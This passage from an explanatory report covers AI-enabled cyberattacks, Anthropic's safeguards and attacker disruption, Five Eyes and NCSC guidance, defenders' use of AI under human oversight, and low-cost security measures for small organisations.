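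Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic also studies what its most capable model could do in an attack before releasing the model more widely. This gives the company time to design safeguards, though it can't be sure its tests will cover everything attackers try.

It's hard to tell how well Anthropic's defenses work. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which is consistent with the safeguards working. But Anthropic both built the safeguards and looked for their failures, and attackers may have found the less capable models sufficient. Anthropic says it disrupted the operations it did find, but it doesn't report how many of the attackers soon returned with new accounts or another model.

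No improvement to Claude would stop attackers from using stolen keys or switching to other models. Public attack frameworks make switching easier, because much of the attacker's system doesn't depend on a particular model. Resellers also make it harder to ban an attacker permanently, because they act as intermediaries between the attacker and the provider.

An AI provider's most distinctive contribution may be information about attackers' work that victims can't see, such as GTG-20006's rebuild cycle. Anthropic shares indicators, attackers' methods and the results of its investigations with governments and industry. A description of how a group gets into email accounts should stay useful longer than the hashes of its malware.

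### Government advice

In June 2026, the heads of six agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned business leaders that AI would transform cyber risk within months. CISA's acting director and the chief executive of the UK's NCSC were among them. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, they recommend five actions:

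1. Connect fewer systems to the internet and limit unnecessary access.
2. Install security fixes faster.
3. Replace or otherwise deal with systems whose makers no longer support them.
4. Strengthen sign-in and regularly review who has access to what.
5. Prepare for breaches, with an emphasis on containing them quickly.

The agencies acknowledge that none of this is new. The list fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, since many of the attackers used stolen credentials or systems their victims had left exposed. None of the five actions depends on recognising a particular malware file, so rebuilding the malware doesn't make them obsolete. Fixing vulnerabilities faster doesn't help against zero-days, but exposing fewer systems gives attackers fewer places to use them.

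The NCSC takes a similar view in its annual review. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals. *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) says the basics are still the best way to repel many of the "commodity attacks" the agency sees, which are common attacks that use widely available methods. The claim is therefore more reassuring about opportunistic criminals than about a state espionage group that has chosen its victim.

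Critics say organisations need more than advice. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* argues that governments have concentrated on restricting AI models when they should be helping critical infrastructure, such as utilities, to defend itself. That help may be harder to get in the US, where former officials and industry leaders feared that CISA no longer had the capacity to provide it, as Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May. British infrastructure operators have help available, but they need to use it and invest much more themselves, according to Woollacott's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (2026).

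### Defenders' own use of AI

Government agencies also want defenders to use AI. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK's AI Security Institute, working with the NCSC, describes three main uses: making systems harder to attack, finding and investigating threats, and automating the response. Automated response is the most relevant to the three-hour case, because a person may not be available in time.

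There is much less evidence about results. Stairwell says its new product uses AI to trace related malware and find affected machines within seconds, but a company's description of its own product can't show how often the AI is right. If the AI misses an infected machine, the attacker stays in the network, and if it wrongly flags a healthy one, it may shut down something important.

Kaye's team at HUMAN Security has a person review every conclusion, Zorz reports. That is sensible for published research but would be too slow for some decisions during an attack. A reasonable compromise is to let software take steps that are easy to undo, such as ending a session, and leave more disruptive ones to people. *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), joint guidance from NCSC-NZ and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts, also calls human oversight essential, but considers strong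 basic security even more important.

Finding flaws faster doesn't help if nobody fixes them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that defenders benefit from the most capable models only if they can access them, quickly decide which flaws matter most, and fix those flaws effectively. For example, if AI finds 100 flaws a month and a company can fix 20, better searching will mostly lengthen the list of unfixed flaws, though choosing the right 20 to fix could still make a large difference.

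### What small organisations can afford

Small organisations may become more attractive targets if AI makes each attack cheaper, but they can't hire a security team that works around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, even before allowing for holidays and illness.

Many of the most relevant measures are much cheaper. The costs in the table are rough judgements and depend on what an organisation already uses.

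| Measure | Likely cost | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passkeys or multifactor authentication | Low | Turn them on and help staff set them up |
| Blocking device code sign-in | Low, if its subscription includes the setting | Check whether any equipment needs it |
| Avoiding guest Wi-Fi | Low | Give travelling staff enough mobile data |
| Limits and alerts on AI keys | Low | Set them and make sure someone reads the alerts |
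| Removing exposed secrets | Low to moderate | Scan apps and code, then revoke what it finds |
| Monitoring at all hours | High | Pay an outside company or hire several people |

In an open letter, the UK government recommends the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which can alert an organisation to a potential attack before it gets worse. It also recommends Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme covering protection against the most common attacks, and says certification is "neither expensive nor difficult" for most businesses. Ministers advise businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

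These measures won't reliably stop a determined state group. They are more likely to work against someone trying thousands of leaked passwords, who can easily move on to a less protected organisation. A small organisation can also delete personal data it no longer needs, which costs little and leaves less to steal however the attacker gets in.
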